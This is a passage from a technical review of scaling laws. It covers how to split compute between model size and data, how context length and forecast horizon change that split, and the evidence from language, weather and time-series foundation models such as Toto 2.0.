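Data quality probably changes the best split, but the 182-fold range is too uncertain to use for planning. It comes from extrapolating to about 4,000 times the compute of the largest possible run in the study. The fitted coefficients also rose with their exponents across the filtered datasets, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.96. A poorly determined fit produces this pattern because a higher coefficient can cancel a higher exponent within the measured range, though Ardalani and colleagues interpret it as a real trade-off between the constants. Several of their fits also have an E close to zero, like the unreliable fits by Schaipp and by Kricheli and colleagues.

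**Data diversity.** A smaller dataset may contain fewer kinds of data as well as fewer tokens. Edwards and colleagues saw a clear trend in forecasting only when the mixture of data was fixed. To shrink the dataset without changing the mixture, they kept the same fraction of every long series, chosen at random. If cutting a series would have left it shorter than the model's context, they randomly kept or dropped the whole series. They tested every model on the full test set.

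A developer who collects more series often also adds new sources. The loss may then fall faster than the fitted data curve predicts, or hardly at all if the new sources don't resemble the test data. Edwards and colleagues call for a way to measure diversity, which would let a scaling law include it as a separate variable.

### Choosing which runs to train

A full grid, which trains every model size on every amount of data, measures the interaction most directly, but most of its compute goes to the few largest models trained on the most data. Fixed-compute curves use more of the budget near the best split. This helps locate the split but provides less evidence about very long or very short training, where the additive law is least accurate.

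Kricheli and colleagues suggest a plan that uses less compute to separate the size and data terms. The developer trains at two widely spaced ratios of tokens to parameters, with half the runs at each and model sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Twenty runs split between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter pass their test for a stable fit. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail a quick version of the test but pass an exact calculation for the model sizes they used. Of the 24 published designs they checked with the quick test, 11 passed, including Hoffmann and colleagues', and 13 failed. Most of the failures were narrow, so those fits are weak but still have some use.

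Videau and colleagues propose an L-shaped plan. One arm trains the smallest models on many different amounts of data, and the other trains models of many sizes on very little data. Measuring the interaction requires four corners, the combinations of small or large models with little or a lot of data. The arms provide three of them and leave out the one that takes the most compute, large models trained on a lot of data, so the Skaling law has to predict it.

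The reported saving in compute of about tenfold is right for Farseer, where the L-shaped runs took 5.1 × 10^21 operations and the full grid took 5.0 × 10^22. On SK-Grid, the L-shaped runs took 6.5 × 10^20 operations and the full grid took 3.1 × 10^21, a saving of just under fivefold. The table shows the average percentage error in predicted loss.

| Runs being predicted | Farseer, additive law, full grid | Farseer, additive law, L-shape | Farseer, Skaling, L-shape | SK-Grid, additive law, full grid | SK-Grid, additive law, L-shape | SK-Grid, Skaling, L-shape |
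|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 1.48 | 4.32 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 6.09 | 0.77 |
| More tokens | 1.98 | 3.29 | 1.35 | 1.44 | 3.63 | 0.55 |
| Much larger on both axes | 2.46 | 9.82 | 1.51 | 5.17 | 14.63 | 1.15 |

The Skaling law fitted to the lower-compute plan beats the additive law fitted to the full grid. The same plan is a poor choice for fitting the additive law, because nothing in that formula can correct for the missing corner of the grid.

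But accurate loss predictions don't guarantee the right split between model size and data. On Farseer, the Skaling fit to the full grid implies that the best number of tokens per parameter falls by about half as compute rises a thousandfold, and the smoothed losses suggest a fall of about 60%. The fit to the L-shaped runs, with α = 0.32 and β = 0.33, implies a fall of only about 10%. The L-shaped plan therefore saves a lot of compute for predicting loss, but a developer choosing a ratio should add some runs between the arms and at least one towards the missing corner.

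### Checks before the large run

Before training anything, a planner can test the design on simulated data by generating losses from a plausible law at the planned values of N and D, adding realistic noise, and checking whether the fit recovers the best split. If it doesn't, the planned runs are too similar.

It is a warning sign if a fitted constant sits at a limit, such as E = 0, or if the recommended model size changes a lot when the planner leaves out a few runs, switches from parabolas to a direct fit, or lets the outer power k vary. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, notes in its checklist that the additive law assumes no interaction between N and D, so a planner who uses that law should test the assumption.

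A close match to the fitted runs is weak evidence that a law will extrapolate well. On Farseer, the additive law explained 99.5% of the variation in randomly held-out runs inside the grid, but its errors were larger outside the grid. The planner should hold out the largest models, the longest runs and, if possible, some runs that combine a large model with a lot of data.

The most direct check is to train the recommended configuration alongside alternatives that use the same compute, as Lovelace and colleagues did for repeated data. Models half and twice the recommended size make poor alternatives because the expected gap in loss is only 0.015 at 10^21 operations. If each run's loss has a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.014, which is almost as large as the gap.

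Models a quarter and four times the recommended size are more informative. If the recommendation is right, they should have nearly equal losses, about 0.06 above that of the recommended size. If one has a lower loss than the other, the best size lies in its direction. Under the corrected law, a difference of 0.014 between them corresponds to a shift of only about 8% in the best size. The planner can run this test at a tenth and a hundredth of the final budget, which also shows whether the best ratio changes with compute. All the models need equally careful tuning, because a poor learning rate at one size would also shift the apparent minimum.

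## How does context length change the split?

A longer context takes more compute per token, which leaves less for parameters and training tokens. It also gives the model more information to predict from. The context length T appears in neither C ≈ 6ND nor the additive law, so a planner who uses them assumes both effects are small.

### What a longer context costs

Kaplan and colleagues count 2N operations per token in the forward pass for the parameters, plus 2 × layers × T × width for attention, the step that compares the token with earlier ones. Their standard model has 12 × layers × width² parameters, so attention adds a fraction T / (12 × width) to the other compute. The backward pass takes twice as much of both, which gives

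C ≈ 6 × N × D × [1 + T / (12 × width)]

They left out the bracket because their contexts were short, and warned that their compute trends may mislead once T exceeds about 12 times the width. (The ratio T / (8 × width) mentioned earlier assumes larger layers and counts attention in both directions, not only backwards.)

How much compute attention adds depends on how much data each token covers. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 36 layers and a width of 1,536, the same shape as the 1-billion-parameter Toto 2.0 model. By this ratio, attention adds 22% to the language model's compute with 4,096 tokens and 178% with 32,768. Toto 2.0 has a context of 4,096 time steps, but it groups them into 128 patches, each treated as one token, so attention adds only 0.7%. Attention would match the rest of Toto 2.0's compute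 at a history of about 590,000 steps, or 67 years of hourly data.

A long history still requires more compute in forecasting, because the model has to process all of it for each forecast. Predicting the coming week from 4,096 hours of history takes 134 patches, including six for the forecast. Predicting it from 512 hours takes 22 patches and about a sixth of the compute. Smaller patches also increase compute, because they divide the same history into more tokens.

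In language modelling, the attention cost also changes the best split. Larger models are wider, so attention adds a smaller fraction to their compute. If depth grows in proportion to width, as in the three largest Toto 2.0 models, width grows as the cube root of N. Writing s for T / (12 × width), the balance between model size and data becomes

αA · N^(−α) = βB · D^(−β) · [1 − s / (3 + 3s)]

The bracket is below 1 because making the model 1% larger adds less than 1% to the compute per token. The table applies this to the budget of 10^21 operations. It uses the corrected constants for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and assumes that every layer attends to the whole context.

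| Context (tokens) | Attention relative to other compute | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Increase in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention ignored | – | 2.78 billion | 60 billion | 22 | – |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 2.75 billion | 52 billion | 19 | 0.01 |
| 32,768 | 1.3 | 2.42 billion | 30 billion | 12 | 0.08 |
| 131,072 | 6.1 | 1.64 billion | 14 billion | 9 | 0.21 |

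The developer makes room for the extra compute mostly by training on fewer tokens. With a context of 32,768, the budget covers only half as many training tokens, while the best model is 13% smaller. The last column shows how much the longer context has to lower the loss to make up for the smaller model and fewer tokens.

### Why the best look-back is finite

Forecasters call the context the look-back. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explains why lengthening it can make forecasts worse, even if attention took no compute. The paper splits the error into two parts. One is the error that a perfect forecaster would make if it saw only the last T steps. The other is the gap between the trained model and that forecaster.

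They describe a stretch of history by its d most important independent features. A longer look-back reveals more features, and they argue that d grows roughly in proportion to T. Each further feature matters less than the one before, with the variance of the i-th falling as i^(−z). A model that sees only d features misses the combined variance of all the others, so

error from missing history ≈ a / d^(z−1)

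For the second part, they assume that the model divides the possible histories into N regions and fits a separate linear forecast in each. N stands for model size here, though it counts regions and not parameters. Each region has about D/N training examples, from which it has to estimate one coefficient for each feature. With noisy data, the resulting error is proportional to the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples:

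error from limited data ≈ b · N · d / D

The constants a and b depend on the series, and b grows with the noise and the forecast horizon. The full theory adds a term for regions that are too coarse, but this term matters mainly for small models.

The sum has a minimum because the benefit of another feature shrinks while the cost of learning it stays the same. Setting the slope to zero gives

d = [ (z − 1) · a · D / (b · N) ]^(1/z)

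The exponent z was below 2 in the paper's datasets, and the theory needs it to be above 1. Ten times as much data therefore raises the best d by a factor of between 3.2 and 10. In the formula, the best look-back also depends on the split, through D divided by N. It gets longer with more data per parameter, so a larger model trained on the same data has a shorter best look-back. If model size and data grow in proportion, the best look-back doesn't change.

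The formula fails when the model is very small for its data, because its coarse regions limit the look-back and more data makes little difference. It also fails when data are very scarce, because the model in effect copies the most similar history it has seen. The best d then grows only as ln D / ln ln D, so going from 100,000 to 1 million examples raises it by about 12%.

Forecasting data are often scarcer than they look because training examples overlap. In hourly data, a window that starts at noon shares almost all its values with one that starts at 1 p.m. A series of D steps therefore provides only about D/T independent windows of length T. ETTh1, a standard dataset of electricity-transformer readings, has about 8,500 hourly steps for training. With a look-back of 336 steps, it provides about 25 separate windows for each of its seven variables.

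The theory also affects how to interpret a curve of loss against data. If every run uses the same context length, the error from not seeing earlier text stays constant however much data the developer adds, so the fit includes it in the irreducible loss E. A developer who lengthens the context as the data grows could get below that apparent limit.

### Tests on forecasting data

Shi and colleagues trained linear models, small neural networks, a transformer and a convolutional network on standard datasets to forecast 192 steps ahead. With the model and the amount of training data fixed, the error fell and then rose as they lengthened the look-back, the number of past steps the model sees. The look-back that gave the lowest error got longer as they added data.

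The best context length can depend more on how quickly the features lose importance than on the amount of data. A linear model trained on a full dataset of daily exchange rates did best with a context of fewer than 30 steps. The same kind of model did best with more than 300 steps on ETTh1, despite training on only about a sixth as much data. The variance of the features fell faster in the exchange rates, which is consistent with the theory.

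Model size had a weaker effect on the best look-back, which hardly changed with size for a network with one hidden layer, where larger versions were still more accurate. Larger versions of the convolutional network had begun to overfit, and they did best with a shorter look-back.

Shi and colleagues also compressed a 336-step history into fewer points before giving it to the model, which removes fine detail but still covers the same period. Compression improved weather forecasts, and the best number of points rose with the amount of training data. It worsened forecasts of road traffic, where data were plentiful. When data are scarce, a developer can therefore use coarser inputs instead of a shorter history. Larger patches may have a similar effect.

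These experiments are good evidence that the best look-back length is finite when a developer trains on one small dataset. They don't show what that length is for a foundation model, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The three largest Toto 2.0 models processed 5 trillion time points, so the error from limited data may still be small with a look-back of 4,096 steps. Khwaja and colleagues trained all five Toto 2.0 models with the same context length, so comparing them can't show which length is best.

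### Using the history to identify the process

A foundation model also needs a long history because it has to infer the behaviour of a new series from the input, while a model trained on a single series can learn that series' behaviour in its parameters. In *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) call this inference generative process identification and separate it from predicting the next value once the process is known.

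Suppose a series follows one of two equally likely rules. Under the first, each value is 0.5 times the previous value, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second rule is the same except that the multiplier is −0.5. Both rules have a memory of one step, meaning that the next value depends only on the latest one and new noise. If the latest value is 1, the right forecast is 0.5 under the first rule and −0.5 under the second. A model given only this value has no way to distinguish the rules, so its best forecast is the average, 0. The table shows what changes when the model is given more of the history and every value so far has been 1.

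| Values seen | Probability of the first rule | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Once the rule is known, the older values don't help predict the next value, but they do help identify the rule. Butera and colleagues prove in general that if a process has a memory of P steps and the last P values don't identify it, a model needs more than P steps of context to reach the lowest possible error. With a window at least as long as the memory, the expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus the average variance among the forecasts of the processes that are still plausible. A longer window reduces the second term by ruling out processes.

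In a test on 1,000 simulated series with a memory of two steps, models trained separately on each series came close to the lowest possible error with a window of two, while a single model trained on all of them needed a much longer window. The shared model also came close to the lowest possible error when its input was the last two values plus 46 older ones, taken from up to 50 steps further back. The older values were too far back to affect the next one directly, so they must have helped the model identify the process behind each series.

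Butera and colleagues found similar behaviour in two published foundation models, Moirai 2.0 and Timer-XL, on traffic, energy and climate data. They gave each model the latest 24 steps and an older stretch of the same series, with a 336-step gap between them. On most datasets, lengthening the older stretch reduced the error much as lengthening an unbroken window did. This evidence is weaker than in the simulation because real series can repeat weekly or yearly patterns across a gap, but it suggests that these models use much of their context to identify the series.

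Models trained on more varied data therefore need a longer context. In another simulation, models trained on several kinds of process did worse than models trained only on the kind being tested when both had a given window, but they caught up or did better with longer windows. On the real datasets, the foundation models needed much longer windows than models trained on the target domain to reach the same accuracy. A developer who adds new domains to a corpus may also have to lengthen the context, which leaves less compute for model size and training.

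Developers can avoid some of this computation when they forecast the same series many times. Butera and colleagues built models with one part that summarizes a long stretch of history and another that combines the summary with recent values. Developers can store the summary and reuse it. For 100 forecasts with a 720-step history and a 24-step recent window, this reduces the number of values the model processes from 74,400 to 3,120. With short recent windows, these models were often about as accurate as standard ones with much longer windows. Butera and colleagues have not yet built a foundation model this way.

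### How much context can a language model use?

Language data show the same competition between context and training. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on a token falls as a power law with its position in the context, since later tokens have more text before them. But on the first few tokens, even fairly small models trained with a context of eight tokens did better than the largest models trained with 1,024. The small models could use all their capacity for short-range patterns. During training, models learned short-range patterns first and longer ones later.

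Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turn this order of learning into a formula. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−c). In a dataset of D tokens, random variation hides links weaker than about D^(−1/2). The longest distance at which a model can learn anything useful therefore grows as

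n ∝ D^(1/(2c))

They also measured how much a longer context can help. The lowest possible loss approaches its limit as n^(−g), where g is 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. Doubling the usable context therefore removes about 20% of the remaining excess loss on the stories and 17% on Wikipedia. Combining the two relations gives a data-scaling law:

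L − E ∝ D^(−g/(2c))

The theory predicts the data exponent without fitting it to the curve of loss against dataset size. Cagnetta and colleagues measured c directly in the text and estimated g from how a trained model's loss falls as it sees more preceding tokens. The prediction matched the measured curves of two kinds of transformer, especially with longer contexts. The theory assumes a large enough model with a context longer than the usable distance. If the context is shorter, the loss levels off early. A developer who runs pilots with a short context may therefore underestimate the value of more data in a full run with a longer context.

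The best training context can also be shorter than the longest available. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, applied their forecasting theory to small GPT-2-style models trained on 200 million to 750 million tokens of web text. For each dataset size, loss was lowest at an intermediate context length, and this length increased with more data. They trained each model until its loss stopped improving, so the optimum comes from scarce data, not from the compute attention requires.

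In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found the same U-shape with more data. They trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books and changed only the context length. Loss on ordinary text was lowest at around 8,192 tokens, while scores on language-understanding and multiple-choice tests peaked at around 2,048. The pattern was similar at all four model sizes. The runs with longer contexts used more compute because of attention, so they would have done even worse with an equal budget.

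Their explanation is that a model that can look up information in its context has less need to store it in its parameters. Their fine-tuning results support this. Models trained with relevant documents in the input answered better when the test supplied helpful documents, but worse when it supplied none. However, the tests after pretraining also used short inputs, so the long-context models had little chance to benefit from their training. For long inputs, *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that continuing to train an existing model on 512,000-token sequences gave better results on 64,000-token tasks than using shorter sequences. It also notes that longer sequences take more compute and may not be the best use of it. The best context length for training depends on how much context users will supply.

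### Context as a variable in scaling laws

*Context Scaling* (2026), a survey, describes the existing scaling laws for context as restricted. One of its examples is the law that Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) propose in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*:

performance = f(training compute) × g(prompt length) × penalty

Both f and g rise towards 1 and level off. The penalty applies when the prompt is longer than the model's context limit. Because the terms multiply, a longer prompt helps more when the model has had more training. Montgomery and colleagues fitted the law to 12 versions of Llama 2, with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and context limits from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens. The average error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common-sense questions and 0.007 for translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. On models not used in the fit, most errors were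 below about 0.07, but one reached 0.26.

This law helps a developer decide how many worked examples to put in a prompt. It doesn't show how to divide a training budget between model size (N) and training data (D), because it combines the two into a single compute figure and leaves out the compute needed to process the context.

The experiments do show that a developer can raise a context limit with little extra compute. Extending the 7-billion-parameter model from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens took 3.4 billion extra training tokens, compared with the 2 trillion in its original training. Including attention, this added only about 0.6% to the compute. But the extended model didn't use the longer context well. On a set of retrieval tests, its accuracy fell from 0.78 with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 0.13 with prompts that filled the context.

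Qiao and colleagues measured what a longer second stage would bring. They first trained models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then continued with sequences of 32,768. Their law has a separate term for each stage:

L = E + A · N^(−α) + B₁ · D₁^(−β₁) + B₂ · D₂^(−β₂)

D₁ is the number of tokens in the short-context stage and D₂ the number in the long-context stage. The loss L covers only tokens that are much easier to predict with distant text than without it, as judged by a separate reference model. The law was fitted to models of 31 million to 245 million parameters and predicted the results for one with 821 million, excluding embeddings, with an error below 2%. Versions with interaction terms did not predict better overall.

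The fitted E is negative, which is impossible for a true limit, so the law can't hold for much larger runs. Within the tested range, the law supports a longer second stage than many developers use. The largest model was still improving on long-context tests after about 100 billion tokens of second-stage training, and the gains remained after fine-tuning.

Training in two stages also avoids much of the compute needed for attention. Qiao and colleagues gave the long-context stage a tenth of the tokens in many of their runs. For their largest model, this takes about half the compute of training on the same number of tokens with a context length of 32,768 throughout.

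A developer could use the law to divide tokens between the stages. Based on the attention ratio, a token in the long stage takes about 2.3 times as much compute as one in the short stage for this model, so at the best division the last token in the long stage should lower the loss about 2.3 times as much as the last one in the short stage. This calculation would favour the long stage too strongly for a general-purpose model, because the loss leaves out the many tokens that a model can predict from nearby text. To get good results on both this loss and ordinary loss, a developer would need to fit a second law to ordinary loss and decide how much weight to give each.

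## How does the forecast horizon change the split?

Most scaling laws for forecasting describe next-step loss, but users usually want a forecast for the next day, week or month. The split with the lowest next-step loss is right for them only if models rank in the same order on next-step loss as on error at the horizon they need.

### How feedback can change the ranking

Many models forecast one step or one patch at a time. The program appends each prediction to the history and runs the model again, so errors in earlier predictions carry into later ones. How fast the errors add up depends on whether they are random or constant. Suppose each value of a series equals the previous one plus random noise with a variance of 1. One model predicts the latest value plus its own random error, with a variance of 0.04. Another always predicts the latest value plus 0.1. The table shows their expected squared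 errors.

| Steps ahead | Model with random errors | Model with a constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| 24 | 24.96 | 29.76 |
| 96 | 99.84 | 188.16 |

The biased model is more accurate one step ahead but less accurate at every horizon beyond four steps. Random errors partly cancel, so their contribution to squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps, while a constant bias adds error in the same direction each time, so its contribution grows with the square of the number of steps.

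Edwards and colleagues fitted all their curves to next-step loss. They explicitly assume that better next-step predictions should also reduce the errors that accumulate when a model uses its own forecasts as input. To support this, they show that forecasts of three series became more coherent as the models grew. They leave scaling laws for different horizons to future work.

The assumption is reasonable for comparing models trained with very different amounts of compute, because the larger run probably improves on most kinds of error. It is less safe for choosing a split, because the candidates use the same compute and have nearly the same loss, so a small difference in the kind of error they make could reverse their ranking. In the language example with 10^21 operations, a model twice the best size had a loss only 0.015 higher.

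### What would have to change for the split to move

A longer horizon makes forecasts worse, but that alone is no reason to change the split. Suppose the additive law holds at each horizon H with its own constants:

L_H(N, D) = E_H + A_H · N^(−α) + B_H · D^(−β)

If a longer horizon only raises the irreducible loss E_H, the best N and D stay the same. They also stay the same if it multiplies A_H and B_H by the same factor. With fixed exponents, the best model size for a given budget is proportional to

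(A_H / B_H)^(1/(α+β))

so the split moves only if the horizon changes the ratio of the two constants. The effect could be large. With the corrected exponents for Hoffmann and colleagues' language models, doubling B_H relative to A_H makes the best model 0.38 times as large and gives it 2.6 times as many training tokens. A planner therefore needs to know whether a longer horizon increases the error from limited data more than the error from limited model size.

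### Evidence from weather models

Weather modellers have looked most closely at how scaling changes with the horizon, but they disagree about the best split even before considering the horizon. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, trained transformers with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. Based on the loss for that six-hour prediction, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.584 and the number of training samples as C^0.431. At those rates, a thousandfold rise in compute would require a model 56 times larger and 20 times as many samples. By contrast, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, found that extra compute reduces validation loss more when it goes into more training data than when it goes into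 a larger model.

When Subramanian and colleagues fed the models' forecasts back into them to predict up to 240 hours ahead, the models trained with more compute had lower errors throughout, although the gains began to level off at the highest budgets. This supports Edwards and colleagues' assumption for models trained with different amounts of compute.

*Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) used the same experimental design and fitted a separate power law of error against compute at each horizon. The slope was steepest for the shortest forecasts and moved towards zero as the horizon grew. Extra compute therefore removed a smaller share of the ten-day error than of the six-hour error.

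This flattening may come from error that no model could remove, rather than from larger runs learning less about distant weather. Some of the error in a ten-day forecast is irreducible because the atmosphere is chaotic, but the fitted power law has no term for it. If the true curve is E_H + K · C^(−γ), where E_H is the irreducible error, its slope on a logarithmic plot is −γ times the share of the error above E_H. When that share drops from 80% to 20%, the slope becomes a quarter as steep, even though γ has not changed. By the argument above, a rise in E_H would not change the split.

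Kiefer and colleagues also fitted error against model size and against data for each of 71 weather variables. For north–south wind near the surface, the fit against data broke down beyond about 180 hours, while the fits against model size held up better across variables. They conclude that more data and a larger model are not interchangeable at long horizons. The fits are weak evidence for this because they follow the compute-optimal path, where model size and data grow together, so their effects can't be separated. Language models trained at a single ratio of tokens to parameters have the same problem.

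### Training and decoding for longer horizons

A developer can train a model on its own multi-step forecasts, which penalizes accumulated errors directly. Subramanian and colleagues did this only in the last 5% of training, with four forecast steps per update, and lowered the error over 36 hours at every training length they tried. The method uses compute that could otherwise go to parameters or data. For a model with 204 million parameters, using eight steps in that final stage raised total training compute from 6 × 10^19 to about 8.4 × 10^19 operations. Memory use also grows with the number of steps.

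The lower error came partly from blurring. When several outcomes are possible, a smooth average has a lower squared error than a sharp forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place. The forecasts of models trained this way lost fine detail, so a developer who needs realistic extremes may prefer a model with a higher average error.

Single-pass decoding avoids the feedback. Toto 2.0 is trained to fill in hidden stretches of a series, so it can predict all the future patches at once. It makes a 1,024-step forecast in one pass, while the previous version of Toto needed up to 16 consecutive passes. But Khwaja and colleagues found that single-pass forecasts of synthetic signals were generally stable only up to about 768 steps. The hidden stretches in training were at most 16 patches, or 512 steps, long, so the horizon a model can handle in one pass may depend on the length of the stretches it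 was trained to fill.

For longer forecasts, Toto 2.0 can forecast one block at a time, adding each block's median forecast to the history as if it were data. This brings back some feedback and discards the model's estimate of its own uncertainty at each block boundary. Liu and colleagues keep more of that information in Moirai 2.0 by continuing the forecast from each of nine quantiles, which gives 81 candidate values for the next step, and then reducing these to nine quantiles. Moirai 2.0 also predicts several patches per pass to limit the build-up of errors, but its performance still declines at longer horizons.

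Single-pass decoding also uses the same number of layers for a patch 700 steps away as for the next patch. The survey *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes Timer-S1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model that uses more layers for more distant patches. Its main layers process the history, and a series of further blocks then predicts one future patch after another, all in one forward pass. In a design like this, the compute per patch depends on the horizon, so a planner can't assume that every patch takes the same 2N operations.

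### Toto 2.0 at 2,048 to 8,192 steps

Khwaja and colleagues tested how far ahead each size of Toto 2.0 could forecast random mixtures of sine waves using block decoding. The longest forecast was 8,192 steps, twice the training context of 4,096.

| Parameters | Behaviour as the horizon grew |
|---|---|
| 4 million | Captured short-range patterns, then became flat or noisy |
| 22 million | Held the pattern for longer, but degraded by 4,096 steps |
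| 313 million | Stable to 4,096 steps, lost structure beyond |
| 1 billion | Kept the pattern at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 steps |
| 2.5 billion | Kept the pattern more accurately, with some loss at 8,192 steps |

The differences between sizes are much clearer here than on standard benchmarks. One reason may be that tiny timing errors add up over a repeating signal. The signal that Khwaja and colleagues plot combines waves with periods of 500, 100 and 20 steps. If a model gets the shortest period wrong by 0.1%, the error on the next step is negligible. But its forecast of that wave is a tenth of a cycle out after 2,048 steps and 0.4 of a cycle out after 8,192, when it predicts peaks close to where the troughs will be. This fault would barely change a next-step loss.

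The test suggests that a larger model helps more at a long horizon, which would favour using compute for parameters. The three largest models were trained on the same amount of data, so more data can't explain why the 1-billion-parameter model stayed accurate for longer than the 313-million-parameter one. But the larger model used more than three times as much compute, and the smaller one might have done as well if it had been trained for longer with equal compute. The two smallest models were also trained on a third less data than the others.

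Khwaja and colleagues call the experiment illustrative and point out that a properly fitted seasonal model would extend these signals cleanly. Real demand or traffic contains noise and changes in behaviour that no model can foresee thousands of steps ahead. The larger models could have a much smaller advantage on such series.

### When longer horizons need more data

An experiment with simulated chaos suggests the opposite. In *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series*, Takemoto (2025) trained transformers on the Lorenz equations, a three-variable system in which small differences in the starting point soon lead to very different paths. To lengthen the horizon, Takemoto kept only every 100th point of the simulation, then every 200th, and so on up to every 1,000th. The model always predicted the next remaining point from the previous 512, so it never used its own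 forecasts as input. For each horizon, a model with 1 million parameters trained on up to 10 billion fresh samples.

Takemoto then counted the samples needed for a correlation of 0.1 between predicted and actual values of one variable. That number grew exponentially with the horizon. At a horizon of 1,000 simulation steps, the model had not reached 0.1 after 10 billion samples. Takemoto estimates that it would need 100 to 200 billion.

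Exponential growth is what a simple argument about chaos predicts. Suppose a small error in what the model has learned doubles every τ steps, and that limited data cause an initial error proportional to D^(−β). To keep the same accuracy at horizon H, the developer has to hold D^(−β) · 2^(H/τ) constant, which gives

D ∝ 2^(H / (βτ))

With β = 0.5, forecasting one doubling time further ahead takes four times as much data. A tenfold increase in data extends the horizon by the same number of steps, however long it already is.

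By the same argument, the required number of parameters should also grow exponentially, but Takemoto did not observe this. At 1,000 steps, models with 1 million and 10 million parameters had almost the same loss, and only a model with 100,000 was clearly worse. Takemoto suggests that a system of three variables is simple enough for a small model. If so, a longer horizon in such a system would shift compute strongly towards data.

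The size comparison is limited because it used the horizon at which 10 billion samples were too few, and the additive law also predicts little gain from extra parameters when data are the bottleneck. All three models had the same learning rate, which may have suited the largest one less. The method of lengthening the horizon also changes the input, since 512 points spaced ten times further apart cover ten times as much history in much less detail. A correlation of 0.1 is a low standard, chosen because small correlations can be useful in predicting financial returns.

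Toto 2.0 and the Lorenz models may simply have been short of different resources. The large Toto models had trillions of data points but might still have lacked the capacity for long forecasts, while the Lorenz models had enough capacity but too few samples. Neither experiment compared models of different sizes at equal compute, so neither measured how the ratio A_H / B_H changes with the forecast horizon.

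### A formula with model size, context and horizon

The broadest attempt to put the horizon into a scaling law is the Unified Scaling Law that Dai and colleagues published in October 2026. They used only published foundation models, testing 21 checkpoints with 4 million to 2.5 billion active parameters on 23 forecasting tasks from energy, transport, weather, cloud computing and other fields. The main tests used contexts of 128 to 8,192 steps and horizons of 48 to 720 steps, which gave 18,768 combinations of model, task, context and horizon. They averaged the results over tasks to get 1,070 points.

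Their measure of error, R, is a model's MASE divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast at the same horizon. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the values from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. An R of 0.7 means that the model's error is 70% of that baseline's. The law is

ln R = c + a · ln H − g · ln T − b · ln N · ln T + q · (ln T)²

T is the context length, H the horizon and N the number of active parameters in millions. With the fitted values, it becomes

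ln R = 0.965780 + 0.042866 · ln H − 0.362138 · ln T − 0.001846 · ln N · ln T + 0.022217 · (ln T)²

The product of ln N and ln T is the interaction term, which means a larger model helps more when it has more history. The squared term makes each further doubling of the context help less, until extra history stops helping.

Dai and colleagues built the formula from local comparisons. They estimated the effect of size within the four model families that come in several sizes, and the effect of context by giving the same model longer inputs. They estimated the effect of the horizon by scoring the same models from the same starting points over different distances. They set the constant c after making these comparisons.

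The law gives R = 0.67 for a model with 313 million parameters, a context of 4,096 steps and a horizon of 96. The table shows how the predicted error changes with each variable.

| Change | Effect on predicted error |
|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters, context of 1,024 | −2.9% |
| Ten times the parameters, context of 8,192 | −3.8% |
| Context from 512 to 1,024 (100 million parameters) | −5.3% |
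| Context from 2,048 to 4,096 (100 million parameters) | −1.1% |
| Context from 4,096 to 8,192 (100 million parameters) | +1.0% |
| Twice the horizon | +3.0% |

At short contexts, doubling the history does more than making the model ten times larger. The gain from history runs out at

T = exp[ (g + b · ln N) / (2q) ]

which is about 3,700 steps for the 4-million-parameter Toto 2.0 model and 4,800 for the one with 2.5 billion. Nearly 600 times as many parameters lengthen the useful context by only 30%.

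With a context of 4,096 steps, a model needs about seven times as many parameters to offset the effect of doubling the horizon. This keeps its error constant relative to the seasonal naive baseline, not in absolute terms. If the baseline's error rises 20% when the horizon doubles, the law implies that an unchanged model's error rises about 24%, because its error relative to the baseline rises about 3% (1.20 × 1.03 ≈ 1.24).

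### How well the law predicts

The law's predictions differ from the measured error by an average of 10.1% on the points used for fitting and 12.8% on 111 points from published benchmark results. These differences are three or four times the gain from making a model ten times larger, so a developer can't use the law to predict whether a particular model will beat another that is ten times smaller.

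The law predicts averages over several horizons much better than individual points. Dai and colleagues tested it on Toto 2.0 after fitting it without any of Toto 2.0's five models, and the typical error on 150 individual points was 11.5%. When they averaged each model's results over five horizons, the error fell to the 1.1% and 1.5% reported earlier for contexts of 2,048 and 4,096 steps, because overestimates at some horizons largely cancelled underestimates at others. The averaged curve is also easy to predict, since it has only five points and slopes gently. If the law's slope is right, a flat line at the correct height would miss those points by only about 3%.

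A version of the law without model size is therefore a useful comparison:

| Formula | Error on fitted points | Error on published results | Error on held-out Toto 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 14.8% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Context and horizon only | 10.0% | 13.0% | 11.8% |
| Full law | 10.1% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

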